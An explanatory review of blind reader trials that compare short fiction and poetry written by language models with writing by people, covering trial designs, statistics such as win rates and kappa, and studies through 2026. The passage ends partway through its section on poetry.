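# Do readers prefer writing by language models to writing by people? Evidence from blind trials across genres

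## How is a preference between machine and human writing tested?

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs, trained on large amounts of text, that write new text in reply to a request. People use them for emails, essays, advertisements, poems and stories, and some self-published novelists use them for whole books. Researchers in computer science, psychology and literary studies have tested whether readers like the results as much as human writing, mainly through blind trials, in which readers judge texts without knowing who or what wrote them.

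*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) compares six earlier trials. Machine texts did better in two, human texts did better in two, and the other two were roughly level. The trials also differed in who wrote the human texts, which model wrote the machine texts and who judged them, so the result of any one trial means little without a description of its set-up.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

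Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. They then train it on people's ratings of its answers so that it follows instructions. The finished model has a recognisable default writing style, and a user who wants a different one has two main options.

Prompting means getting text from a general model using only instructions and examples. A prompt can be one line or several pages. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used a long prompt with twenty excerpts from an author's books, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of the scene to write.

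Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen texts. The same researchers bought the works of 30 living authors, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, and had a model describe what happens in each excerpt. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for each author, with the descriptions as requests and the original excerpts as the correct replies. A short request with a new description then produced a passage in the author's style. Readers with graduate training in writing judged the prompted and fine-tuned passages very differently, so a result for one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

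A model also chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt gives a different text each time. Whoever runs the trial can take the first text or pick from many.

### Three trial designs

In a pairwise choice, the reader sees one text by a machine and one by a person and picks between them. Researchers shuffle the order so that position doesn't favor either source. The result is a win rate, the share of choices that go to the machine's text, and 50% is parity. This design picks up small differences well because the reader has both texts in view. But it doesn't measure how much the reader likes either text, so a reader who finds both stories dull leaves the same record as one who loves both. The wording of the question also matters. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked in one task which excerpt was better written overall and in another which was closer to a particular author's voice, and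 a reader can sensibly pick different excerpts for the two questions.

With separate ratings, the reader sees one text at a time and scores it, say from 1 to 5. Ratings show how large a gap is and whether either text is any good. But people use scales differently, so one reader's 3 can be another's 5. When Marco and colleagues combined ratings from several trials, they rescaled each reader's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. Ratings of separate qualities can also reflect a single overall impression of the text, which is known as a halo effect. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024), judges scored very short stories for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness. The four scores rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.74 among ordinary readers and 0.83 to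 0.89 among experts, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

The remaining design adds an author label that tells readers, truthfully or not, whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Researchers assign the labels at random and keep the text the same, so any difference in ratings must come from the label. The disclosure penalty is the drop in a text's rating when readers learn that AI wrote it or helped to write it. Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025) describes one such trial. The researchers had an AI write a story, then told half the participants that an AI wrote it and let the other half believe that a person had.

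Such a trial measures the effect of readers' beliefs about who wrote a text. Because it uses only one story, written by a machine, it cannot show whether machines write better than people. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) varied both the text and the label. It paired each of 30 short pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* with a GPT-4 version in the same style, and showed the pairs under different labels. This design can separate the effect of the text from that of the label.

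### Detection, preference and purchase

Reports on these trials often conflate three questions: whether readers can tell who wrote a text, which text they like better, and which one they would choose or pay for. The answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. A reader might correctly guess that a machine wrote a detective story, enjoy it more than the human-written story it was paired with, and still buy the human author's next book.

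In the trial by Ismayilzada and colleagues, ordinary readers correctly identified whether a person or a machine had written a story 81% of the time, and they rated the machine stories 1.19 points higher for creativity on a five-point scale. Expert judges were right 94% of the time and rated the human stories 1.25 points higher. Both groups could usually tell the stories apart, but they disagreed about which were better. So a finding that readers "can't tell the difference" doesn't show which text they prefer, and readers who prefer the machine's text may still know that a machine wrote it.

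Detection also depends heavily on the readers and the material. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), which used opinion pieces about remote work, individual judges did only slightly better than chance. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) treats detection as a skill. Untrained readers tended to expect machine prose to be static and highly cohesive, but with feedback they stopped treating those features as decisive. A detection rate therefore applies to particular readers with a particular level of experience. AI detectors are software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, and their scores do not measure quality either.

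Purchases are harder to study because buyers see a cover, a price and a name before reading a word. Some experiments partly address this by requiring readers to give up money or effort for their choice. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025), who ran the Bowdoin trial, asked 654 participants how much money or work they would give to finish a story. The AI label lowered their ratings of the story but did not change how much they would give or how long they spent reading. If readers' ratings can differ from what they would give up for a story, a win rate from a blind trial is weak evidence for predicting sales.

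### Turning an odds ratio into a win rate

Papers on pairwise trials often report an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If readers pick the machine's text in two pairs out of three, the machine's odds are 2 and the human writer's odds are 0.5. The odds ratio is 2 divided by 0.5, or 4, even though readers picked the machine's text twice as often as the human one.

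The general rule follows directly. If the win rate is *p*, the human text wins the remaining 1 − *p*, and

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{\sqrt{\text{OR}}}{1+\sqrt{\text{OR}}}.$$

The square is there because each choice counts twice, as a win for one text and a loss for the other. Values above 1 mean that readers chose the machine's text more often than the person's.

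| Odds ratio | Win rate of the machine's text |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 9 | 75% |
| 16 | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues analysed their data with two rows for every judgement, so the square root of their odds ratio gives the odds that readers picked the machine's text. For one comparison they report an odds ratio of 8.16 and a predicted win rate of 74%. The square root of 8.16 is about 2.86, and 2.86 divided by 3.86 is 0.74, which matches the predicted win rate. Readers therefore picked the machine's text a little less than three times as often as the human one. The 8-fold preference described in their supplement is the ratio of odds.

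The conversion holds only when the ratio is the machine's odds of winning divided by the human writer's odds in the same pairs. It is approximate when a paper pools several models into one ratio. Some papers instead report the plain odds of a machine win, where a value of 4 means a win rate of 80%.

### Agreement between readers

A win rate is an average, and readers can reach the same average in very different ways. Kappa is a measure of how far they agree on particular texts, beyond what chance alone would produce:

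$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

Kappa measures how much readers agree beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For example, three readers might judge the same ten pairs of texts, all picking the same text in six pairs and splitting two against one in the other four. In a split, only one of the three possible pairings of readers agrees, so average agreement is (6 × 1 + 4 × ⅓) / 10, or 0.73. If the readers chose machine and human texts equally often overall, chance agreement would be 0.5, and kappa would be (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), about 0.47.

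"No preference" is a fair description of a 50% win rate when kappa is near 0, because either readers see little difference between the texts or their tastes cancel out. It is a bad description when kappa is near 1, since readers then agree about nearly every pair and prefer the machine's text in half of them and the person's in the rest.

In the trial by Chakrabarty and colleagues, agreement between readers (kappa) ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 among the trained readers and from 0.08 to 0.26 among the general readers, who had no professional or graduate training in writing or criticism. A win rate can still be meaningful when kappa is low, because hundreds of people can share a slight preference for one kind of text even if any two of them often disagree about a given pair. But a low kappa makes the win rate a poor guide to what the next reader will choose.

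### What researchers decide before any reader sees a text

The choice of human writers may matter most. If a model beats online workers writing for a small fee, that doesn't show it would beat a novelist. In the comparisons that Marco and colleagues collected, the human writers ranged from average writers and writing students to professionals and canonical authors. Both of the trials that the human texts won used professional writers and expert literary judges, so those two alone can't show whether the stronger writers or the stricter judges explain the result. In another trial, average readers preferred the machine's texts to those of top writers, which suggests that the judges made the difference, though the texts were of a different kind.

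The machine-written texts vary as much. Each result applies to a particular model at a particular date, and many published trials used models that their makers have since replaced several times. The prompt also matters. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) compared stories that GPT-5 wrote from basic and detailed prompts, using software that scores how similar two texts are. Detailed prompts produced stories closer to human ones in all three genres. In the genre with the widest gap, the scores were 0.564 for detailed prompts and 0.486 for basic ones. Similarity to human writing is not the same as quality, but a trial with a one-line prompt tests the model's default style, which may not be the best it can do.

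The result of a trial also depends on how the texts were selected. If a researcher generates ten stories and enters the best one against a person's only draft, the trial tests the researcher's taste as well as the model. Milder forms of selection are common and often reasonable. Chakrabarty and colleagues regenerated a fine-tuned passage when it copied the original author or left out required content, and they used another model to repair grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned passages. Their human writers had no time limit. Human texts can be selected too. One collection in the reanalysis by Marco and colleagues took its 12 human stories from *The New Yorker*, whose editors had already chosen them from many others.

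Differences in length can unintentionally decide a trial. Ismayilzada and colleagues asked people and models for stories of at most five sentences. The models used more words, and ordinary readers gave higher creativity ratings to stories with a greater number of different words. Some of the models' lead may therefore be due to length. Setting a word limit or pairing texts of matched length removes most of the problem.

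The results also depend on who the readers are. General readers usually come from online platforms where people do small tasks for pay, and some of them rush. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. They also required written reasons for each choice, ran these through an AI detector, and dropped participants who had used a chatbot to write them. "Expert" readers can be different kinds of judges, from the 28 writers from leading graduate programmes in that trial to the two trained research assistants in the one by Ismayilzada and colleagues.

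### Why thousands of readers cannot make up for a handful of texts

Every trial uses a sample of readers to represent all readers, and a sample of texts to represent "machine writing" and "human writing". Choosing the texts is called text sampling, and if a trial uses few texts, its result may reflect only those texts.

An invented case shows the size of the problem. Say that machine and human stories are equally good on average, but that pairs differ: in some the machine's story wins 70% of the time, in others 30%, with a typical spread (standard deviation) of 20 percentage points around parity. A researcher picks five pairs and shows them to 100 readers, which gives 500 choices. The uncertainty in the measured win rate has one part from the texts and one from the choices:

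$$\text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{20^2}{5} + \frac{46^2}{500}} \approx 9.2 \text{ points.}$$

(The 46 is the typical spread of a single yes-or-no choice in this example, in percentage points.) A win rate of 59% would not be unusual here, even though the true rate is 50%. With 10,000 readers, the second term nearly disappears, but the standard error falls only from 9.2 to 8.9. If the researcher keeps the 100 readers and spreads their 500 choices over 50 pairs, it falls to about 3.5. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a count of more than 86,000 people who took a *New York Times* quiz on AI writing in 2026. Even a group that large gives a precise estimate of preferences only for the passages it saw.

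Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, calculated, for psychology experiments in general, the chance of detecting a real, medium-sized effect with either 8 or 32 test items and up to 4,096 participants. When the items are few or vary a lot, that chance levels off below 100%, sometimes far below, however many participants are added. Their rule of thumb is that a study with 300 participants and 10 items, or the reverse, usually gains more from adding ten to the smaller group than to the larger. An analysis that ignores differences between items also produces too many false positives, because it can mistake chance differences between the selected items for a real effect.

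Trials of machine writing often rest on few independent texts, even when they collect many judgements. *Can Humans Detect AI?* collected 1,999 judgements on only 41 documents, and warns that its effective sample is smaller than the number of judgements. The fine-tuning part of the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues has 4,320 judgements on 30 machine excerpts, one for each author. One of the collections that Marco and colleagues reanalysed has 60 machine stories but only 5 human ones. Another has 60 human texts, all by the same novelist. Machine texts can also resemble one another, in which case they provide less information than the same number of independent texts. The basic-prompt stories in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* were more alike than the human stories.

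Using too few texts also makes it unclear what the trial is comparing. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999) made this point about psychology in general. If the only machine story is about a dragon and the only human story is about a divorce, readers who prefer the machine's story may simply prefer stories about dragons. Giving both writers the same subject helps, and so does using many subjects.

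Simonsohn (2025) argues in *Stimulus Plots* that five to ten well-chosen items can be more than enough in many situations, and that researchers should show the result for each item instead of only the average. In one experiment that he reanalysed, participants chose partners for a task from photographs of Black and White people in expansive or constricted poses. For the Black partners, the average effect of the pose was close to zero, yet about half of them showed a significant effect individually. Participants chose one man 47% of the time in a constricted pose and 13% of the time in an expansive one. Simonsohn's advice suits label trials well, because the text stays the same and only the label changes, so a few carefully chosen stories can show that labels matter. It is less suited to testing whether readers prefer machine writing to human writing, because that question concerns two very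 large bodies of text, and five stories from each are a small sample, however well chosen.

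## Do general readers prefer machine-written short fiction?

In August 2026, newspapers from Italy to Malaysia reported that readers rate ChatGPT's short stories above stories by people. The finding comes from *Bot or not* (2026), by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, and is based on six stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. Each of 1,682 adults read one story labeled as written by either a person or an AI. The label was false for half the readers.

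Readers rated the story's quality and how much it engaged them. The engagement score covered attention, identification with the characters, emotional involvement and mental imagery, according to the Chinese newspaper 新京报 (*Beijing News*, 2026). ChatGPT's stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). Believing that a person had written the story raised scores by about 3%. An earlier version of the paper, with 1,498 readers, had the same pattern. Readers who thought well of AI also gave higher scores to stories labelled as AI-written, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*.

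This trial was not strictly blind, because every reader saw a label. But each label appeared on both kinds of story, so the effect of the label largely cancels out when the two kinds are compared. As a rough estimate from the percentages, the text mattered about twice as much as the label. If the two effects simply add, and a human story labelled as AI-written scores 100 for quality, then a correctly labelled human story scores about 103, a correctly labelled ChatGPT story about 106, and a ChatGPT story labelled as human-written about 109. On this estimate, readers given the correct labels would still have rated ChatGPT's stories slightly higher.

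A 6% lead is not large. If the human stories averaged 5 points, the machine's would average 5.3. The bigger worry is that each side had only three stories. If the average scores of stories from one source typically differed by 0.3 of a point (an invented but modest figure), the choice of stories alone would make the gap between two three-story averages vary by 0.3 × √(2/3), or about 0.24 of a point. A lead of 0.3 is not much more than that. Matching the themes reduces this variation a little, but having some 280 readers for each story does not.

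Sears and Weisberg also ran two detection studies with another 905 adults. Each participant read one human story and one ChatGPT story on the same theme, and guessed which was which. They were right 39% of the time in one study and 52% in the other. The paper correctly reports that people did no better than chance, but 39% is worse than chance. If the readers split about evenly between the studies, random guessing would give a result within about five points of 50% in 95% of such studies. The readers who scored 39% were noticing a real difference between the stories but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Readers did better if they said they knew AI systems well, but not if they said they knew literature well.

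### The *New York Times* quiz

Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson of *The New York Times* tested the question on a far larger audience with an online quiz in March 2026. Readers saw five pairs of short passages and picked the one they liked better in each pair. The machine passages came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to choose an existing piece of strong writing and write its own version "using its own voice", according to the introduction reproduced in Briefly's *Who's a Better Writer*. The human writers included Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin. SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors* reports that more than 86,000 people took the quiz and 54% of them preferred the AI's passages.

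That 54% may not be a win rate. With five pairs nobody can tie, so every reader ends up with a majority for one side, and the reported figure describes people. If it counts those who picked the machine at least three times out of five, the share of individual choices that went to the machine was smaller. Taking the choices as independent, with the same win rate *p* in every pair, the chance of a majority for the machine is

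$$P(\text{3 or more of 5}) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

This comes to 54% when *p* is about 52%. On either reading the preference is slight.

This result may not extend beyond the five pairs. The number of readers adds little error, since the standard error of 54% among 86,000 people is 0.17 percentage points. The error from using only five pairs depends on how much the pairs differed. The table uses two invented sets of results, both averaging 54%, to show the range of possibilities.

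| Invented win rates in the five pairs | Standard error across pairs | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 61%, 54%, 47%, 38% | 5.5 points | 39% to 69% |
| 58%, 56%, 54%, 52%, 50% | 1.4 points | 50% to 58% |

With five pairs, the interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way, compared with 1.96 for a large sample. In the top row, the uncertainty from the pairs is more than thirty times the uncertainty from the readers, and the result is compatible with a clear preference for human writing. Even in the bottom row, where the human passage never wins, the interval only just excludes an even split.

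The way the passages were paired also gave Claude some advantages. Claude chose the human passages and then wrote its own versions in response, whereas McCarthy and Le Guin had no passage to respond to. Within days of the quiz's appearance, mleddy (2026) objected in *AI or Humans?* to Claude's choosing the passages. The blogger found some of the human samples not especially good, and thought that any reader of modern American poetry would recognise one of them. A reader who recognises a passage is no longer judging blind, though that could help the human side as easily as hurt it. The inclusion of poetry also means that the quiz was not purely a test of fiction.

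A more basic objection is that people don't usually read novels in short excerpts. A few sentences from the middle of a book depend on what came before, such as who is speaking, what they want and why the rhythm has changed. Quiz readers saw these sentences without that context, next to a passage written to stand alone at that length. FlowingData (2026) made the related point that short isolated passages do not require sustained coherence, and guessed that longer ones would probably favour people for now. This seems to limit what the quiz can show about literature, but it does not explain the preference in the trials that follow, where readers judged complete stories.

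### Lawrence's flash-fiction tests

Mark Lawrence, a fantasy novelist, has run two public tests on his blog using flash fiction, stories of about 350 words. He chose the form because he thought AI does best at it. He reasoned that humans would win a novella contest outright, so people would learn little from it about how far the technology had come.

Lawrence's September 2023 test, described in *So ... is AI writing any good?* (2023), began with eight pieces about meeting a dragon, four by GPT-4 and four by published authors. Two more human pieces arrived late. Readers rated each piece and voted on whether an AI had written it. *AI writing results* (2023) reports between 374 and 911 votes per poll. The human pieces did better on the whole, but machine pieces came second and third. Another GPT-4 piece, for which Lawrence had requested nineteenth-century language, was clearly unpopular. Voters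 could see the running scores, and about two-thirds of the votes came in after Lawrence had revealed the answers, so much of the voting was not blind.

Two years later Lawrence repeated the exercise with GPT-5 and better-known authors: Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts, Christian Cameron (who also writes as Miles Cameron) and himself. Together they have sold around 15 million books. *So ... is AI writing any good? .... PART 2!* (2025) describes the set-up. Each author wrote one piece to the prompt "a demon", and GPT-5 wrote four with minimal further instruction about tone or setting. Lawrence also had it include some swearing and em-dashes, so that readers could not use either to tell the human and machine pieces apart.

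Lawrence reported in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (2025) that the machine's stories had the higher average rating this time. They included the readers' favourite, about a narrator who meets a demon at a bus stop, goes to a café with it and speaks a name aloud at its request. A human story came second. Readers as a group correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written three of the stories, got three wrong and could not decide on two. One of the four human authors also took the test, got four of five guesses wrong and put two machine stories at the top.

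Lawrence says that neither test was rigorous, and the 2025 result is weaker than the vote totals suggest. About 3,000 people voted on who wrote the first story, but only 1,129 rated the last one, so different stories had partly different judges. The question "Was it AI?" also appeared directly above the rating question for each story. Readers who had just decided that a machine wrote a story may have rated it lower, whoever the author was. And with four stories on each side, a machine story would have a 50% chance of ranking first even if the source made no difference.

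Critics focused on the human entries. The essay *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing fiction* argued that most of the eight stories, human and machine, were poor, and that only one, written by a person, was competent. In that story, a demon explains possession in terms of tenancy law, under which mistreating the property is grounds for eviction. Lawrence had already conceded that his contributors mostly write long series and produced their pieces fairly quickly, and that another author had declined because short fiction was not their strength.

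The criticism is a good reason not to conclude that GPT-5 writes better than Robin Hobb, but it doesn't change which stories readers preferred. They rated GPT-5's demon stories higher than those by four successful fantasy authors. These readers had come to a novelist's blog and presumably like this kind of writing, but if most of the stories were bad, they either didn't notice or didn't mind.

### Two machine stories and one by Moravia

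Michael Farrell, a translation researcher in Milan, tested a longer form, comparing a story by a canonical author, Alberto Moravia, with two by GPT-4o. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (2026) describes a session of about 45 minutes with 20 volunteers at the public library in Mortara, a northern Italian town of under 16,000 people. They read the three stories in Italian, in random order and without titles. Moravia's *L'incosciente*, from 1954, has 1,807 words. GPT-4o was told to imitate its plot and style, and produced stories of 1,626 and 1,331 words. Farrell told nobody that AI was involved. He excluded two volunteers who had not rated all three stories.

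On a scale from 0 to 10, readers gave Moravia's story an average of 6.83 and GPT-4o's two stories 7.33 and 7.42. Moravia's story took six first places and GPT-4o's took nine and seven, with ties allowed. GPT-4o's total of 16 is close to the 15 or so, out of 22, that it would get if readers had no preference, since it wrote two of the three stories.

The ratings are not much more decisive. Scores for a single story typically varied by about two points, and with 18 readers a gap of 0.6 is roughly one standard error. Farrell calls the differences modest and the interpretation tentative. He also notes that readers in his earlier experiments had been especially likely to mistake these two machine stories for human work, so the stories were not a random sample of GPT-4o's output. Some of the volunteers knew him, and at least two knew what he studies. One of them, who taught French at a university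 and regularly checked student essays for AI, identified both machine stories.

In their written comments, readers praised Moravia for his narrator, humour and characters, but complained about the slow pace. They found GPT-4o's stories fluent and moving but sometimes clichéd, predictable or preachy. When asked whether they recognised an author, readers connected GPT-4o's stories with Cesare Pavese and Italo Calvino, two of Moravia's contemporaries. The only suggestion for Moravia's story was an English novelist whose description fits Nick Hornby. No reader mentioned the grammatical mistakes and English-sounding constructions that Farrell had previously documented in GPT-4o's Italian.

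### Two hundred stories by students and ChatGPT

All the trials so far used very few texts, which is a weakness. Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) avoided it in *I, ChatGPT* by writing 100 prompts, each asking for an entertaining story of up to 400 words on a different topic, such as a creative saleswoman. A hundred German undergraduates answered one prompt each, in 50 minutes on computers with no internet connection. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered all 100 in September 2023. ChatGPT's stories all followed the instructions, but the researchers replaced ten student stories that didn't, nine of them because they lacked a title.

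They then gave each of 380 online readers one of the 200 stories at random, so each story had about two readers. The researchers did not mention AI until the final questions. The main outcome was transportation, or absorption in a story, which they measured with five questions, such as whether the reader felt mentally involved in the narrative.

| Measure (1 to 7) | Student stories | ChatGPT stories | Standardised difference, *d* |
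|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 4.90 | 4.65 | 0.21 in favour of students |
| Enjoyment | 4.89 | 4.94 | 0.04 in favour of ChatGPT |
| Appreciation (found it thought-provoking, for example) | 3.59 | 3.59 | 0.00 |
| Novelty | 3.99 | 4.08 | 0.06 in favour of ChatGPT |

Here *d* is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of readers' scores. By convention 0.2 is small. It has a more intuitive translation, which also makes it comparable with a win rate. Pick one reader of a machine story and one reader of a human story at random. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread on both sides, the chance that the machine's reader gave the higher score is

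$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below the given value and *d* is positive when the machine is ahead. For transportation *d* is −0.21, which gives 44%. For enjoyment it is 0.04, which gives 51%.

The deficit in transportation is the only statistically significant difference in the table, and it is fragile. Its 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.41, so the true gap could be close to zero. The researchers registered the comparison in advance, which strengthens the result. But they tested four measures of readers' experience, and if the measures were unrelated, the probability of at least one crossing the usual threshold by luck would be about 19%. The measures are related, so the real figure is lower. Length might also explain part of the gap, since the student stories averaged 406 words and ChatGPT's 318, and longer stories were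 slightly more absorbing. Appel and colleagues tested this explanation and did not find a significant effect. They favour a difference in pronoun use, which belongs with the other explanations based on style.

They had also expected reactions to the students' stories to vary more than reactions to ChatGPT's, since some students write much better than others. That did not happen on any measure. But each story had two readers, so differences in taste could easily hide differences in quality between stories.

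The enjoyment result is mostly compatible with the trials in which machines came out ahead. Its interval includes a ChatGPT lead of up to *d* = 0.24, or a win rate of about 57% by the formula above. The 54% preference in the *Times* quiz corresponds to a *d* of about 0.14, which is well within that interval. The trial does make it unlikely that readers strongly prefer either GPT-3.5's writing or students', at least for stories of this kind. Even that may depend on genre. Appel and colleagues cite Raffloer and Green (2025), in which readers enjoyed AI's romance and science fiction stories more than those of graduate students.

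Other early trials also found near-parity. In May 2023 Rachel Son and colleagues tested a 1,000-word ChatGPT story on 260 American adults and found no difference in understanding, focus or emotional engagement between it and a human version, according to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations. The University of Florida's *AI- or Human-Written Scripts?* explains that the researchers made the human version by keeping ChatGPT's storyline and adding metaphors, similes and imagery. The trial therefore tested only the effect of those additions to a machine-made plot. Chu and Liu, who were mainly studying the effect of the author label, found ChatGPT's stories nearly as good as human ones but less engaging, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024).

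### Readers tend to credit people with the stories they like

Several of these trials asked readers to guess the author as well as judge the story, and the two answers seem to be connected. In Lawrence's 2023 test, the machine piece that voters liked best was one they wrongly thought a person had written. Appel and colleagues have the clearest evidence, because their readers rated the story before anyone mentioned AI. Readers who later thought a machine had written it had tended to enjoy it less (a correlation of −0.13) and find it less absorbing (−0.18). They were also much less likely to think the author was a professional (−0.43).

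Farrell found a similar pattern across two groups. In one of his earlier experiments, translation students had ranked the same three stories by how likely they were to be written by AI. Their ranking was the exact reverse of the library readers' order of enjoyment. The students thought the Moravia story was the most likely to be AI-written, and the library readers liked it least. With three stories, an exact reversal happens by chance one time in six, so this is only weak evidence.

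If liking a story makes readers think that a person wrote it, detection will fall below 50% whenever readers prefer the machine's story. That would explain the 39% in Sears and Weisberg's study, although their pair of stories may have misled readers for some other reason. It would also mean that "readers couldn't tell" and "readers preferred the machine" are sometimes the same finding measured twice. The connection is far from complete, however, since ordinary readers in the trial by Ismayilzada and colleagues could usually identify the author and still gave the machine's stories higher marks.

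### Do the fiction trials agree?

| Trial | Model | Human writers | Stories or passages (machine / human) | Length | Readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, 2023 | GPT-4 | Published fantasy authors | 4 / 6 | About 350 words | 374 to 911 per poll | Human pieces ahead on the whole |
| Appel and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Undergraduates | 100 / 100 | Up to about 400 words | 380 | Enjoyment level; human stories slightly more absorbing |
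| Farrell | GPT-4o | Alberto Moravia | 2 / 1 | 1,331 to 1,807 words | 18 | Machine's averages slightly higher |
| Lawrence, 2025 | GPT-5 | Bestselling fantasy authors | 4 / 4 | About 350 words | About 1,100 to 3,000 per poll | Machine ahead |
| Sears and Weisberg | ChatGPT | Human short-story authors | 3 / 3 | Short stories | 1,682 | Machine 6% ahead on quality, 8% on engagement |
| *New York Times* quiz | Claude Opus 4.5 | McCarthy, Le Guin and others | 5 / 5 | Short passages | More than 86,000 | 54% preferred the machine |

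Machine texts came out ahead in four of these six trials, but those four included only 14 machine texts in total. The trial with 100 machine texts found no difference in enjoyment. The machine's lead could therefore be an accident of which texts were tested. But the small trials had different organisers, languages and kinds of story, and chance should have favoured the human texts about as often. Ismayilzada and colleagues also found a much larger lead among ordinary readers, though the length of the machines' stories may explain part of it.

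The age of the model fits the results better. In tests from 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tied with human writers or lost narrowly. The leads over human writers came from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Lawrence's two tests are the closest to a direct comparison because he ran both for much the same audience, and the result reversed within two years. But Lawrence also changed the prompt and the authors, and stopped showing scores during the vote. Improvement in the models is the most likely explanation for the overall pattern, but no trial compared old and new models using the same prompts and readers. Developers have released stronger models since all six trials.

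The standing of the human writers, by contrast, explains almost nothing about these results. Undergraduates tied with GPT-3.5, while Robin Hobb and her colleagues lost to GPT-5, and Moravia did about as well as chance would predict. Famous writers have proven skill at their usual length and in their usual form, but most of these trials used a different length or form.

The evidence suggests that general readers do not reliably prefer short fiction by people when the stories are not truthfully labelled. With models from 2024 onwards, they slightly prefer the machine-written stories, though a sizeable minority, often nearly half, would still choose the human story.

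## Does the preference hold for poetry and humour?

Readers clearly preferred machine-written poems to human ones in a trial by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh, even though poems and jokes depend on exact wording more than stories do and so might seem harder for a machine to write well. Porter and Machery had predicted that readers would rate the two kinds of poem about equally. Their 2024 paper, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, started a debate about what such a preference means, and most later poetry trials respond to it.

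### Ten poets and their imitations

The trial used 50 poems by ten English-language poets: Chaucer, Shakespeare, Samuel Butler, Byron, Whitman, Dickinson, T. S. Eliot, Ginsberg, Plath and the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky. Porter and Machery used a one-line prompt to ask ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for a short poem in the style of each poet. They kept the first five results for each poet.

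In the first experiment, 1,634 American adults each read five poems by one poet and ChatGPT's five imitations, and guessed whether a person had written each. They were right 46.6% of the time. Because everyone read equal numbers of both, readers judged ChatGPT's poems human about 7 percentage points more often than the poets' own. The five poems that readers least often judged human were all written by people. Even so, most of the guessing was close to random. Readers barely agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.005), and the shared error is visible only because there were 16,340 guesses.

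In the second experiment, 696 other adults rated ten poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm, wit and originality, each on a seven-point scale. Five poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and five were imitations of the other poets. Porter and Machery randomly split the readers into three groups. They told one group that the poets had written all ten poems and another that an AI had. They told the third group nothing about the authors, and these readers guessed each poem's authorship after rating it.

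| Comparison | Gap in points | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality: ChatGPT's poems over the poets' | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Rhythm: ChatGPT's poems over the poets' | 1.17 | 0.85 |
| Originality: ChatGPT's poems over the poets' | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.04 |
| Overall quality: readers told "a poet" over readers told "an AI" | 0.81 | 0.51 |

ChatGPT's poems scored significantly higher on every quality except originality. The *d* of 0.67 for overall quality corresponds to a win rate of about 68%, far above the 54% in the *New York Times* quiz. The lead doesn't depend on labels telling readers who wrote the poems. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the 230 readers who were told nothing about authorship, and found averages of 5.30 for ChatGPT's poems and 4.18 for the poets'.

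Each of the five ChatGPT poems outscored each of the five human poems. If the source made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 252. But no poet was both imitated and represented by a real poem, so readers were comparing imitations of Byron and Plath with real poems by Chaucer and Eliot. Some of the gap may come from which poets were in each group.

The label mattered nearly as much as the text. If the two effects add, a ChatGPT poem labelled as AI-written would score only about 0.2 points higher than a real poem with its poet's name on it. As Chen and colleagues point out, the human label also included a known poet's name, so the label's 0.81-point effect may partly reflect fame.

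### Difficulty as a sign of the machine

Porter and Machery think readers preferred ChatGPT's poems because they were easier to understand. The imitations in the rating experiment have fairly obvious subjects. The Plath imitation is about sadness, and the Whitman imitation is about the beauty of nature. Eliot's poem was "The Boston Evening Transcript", a 1915 satire that compares the readers of a now-defunct newspaper to a field of corn. When readers in the guessing experiment explained their answers, they used phrases like "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about ChatGPT's.

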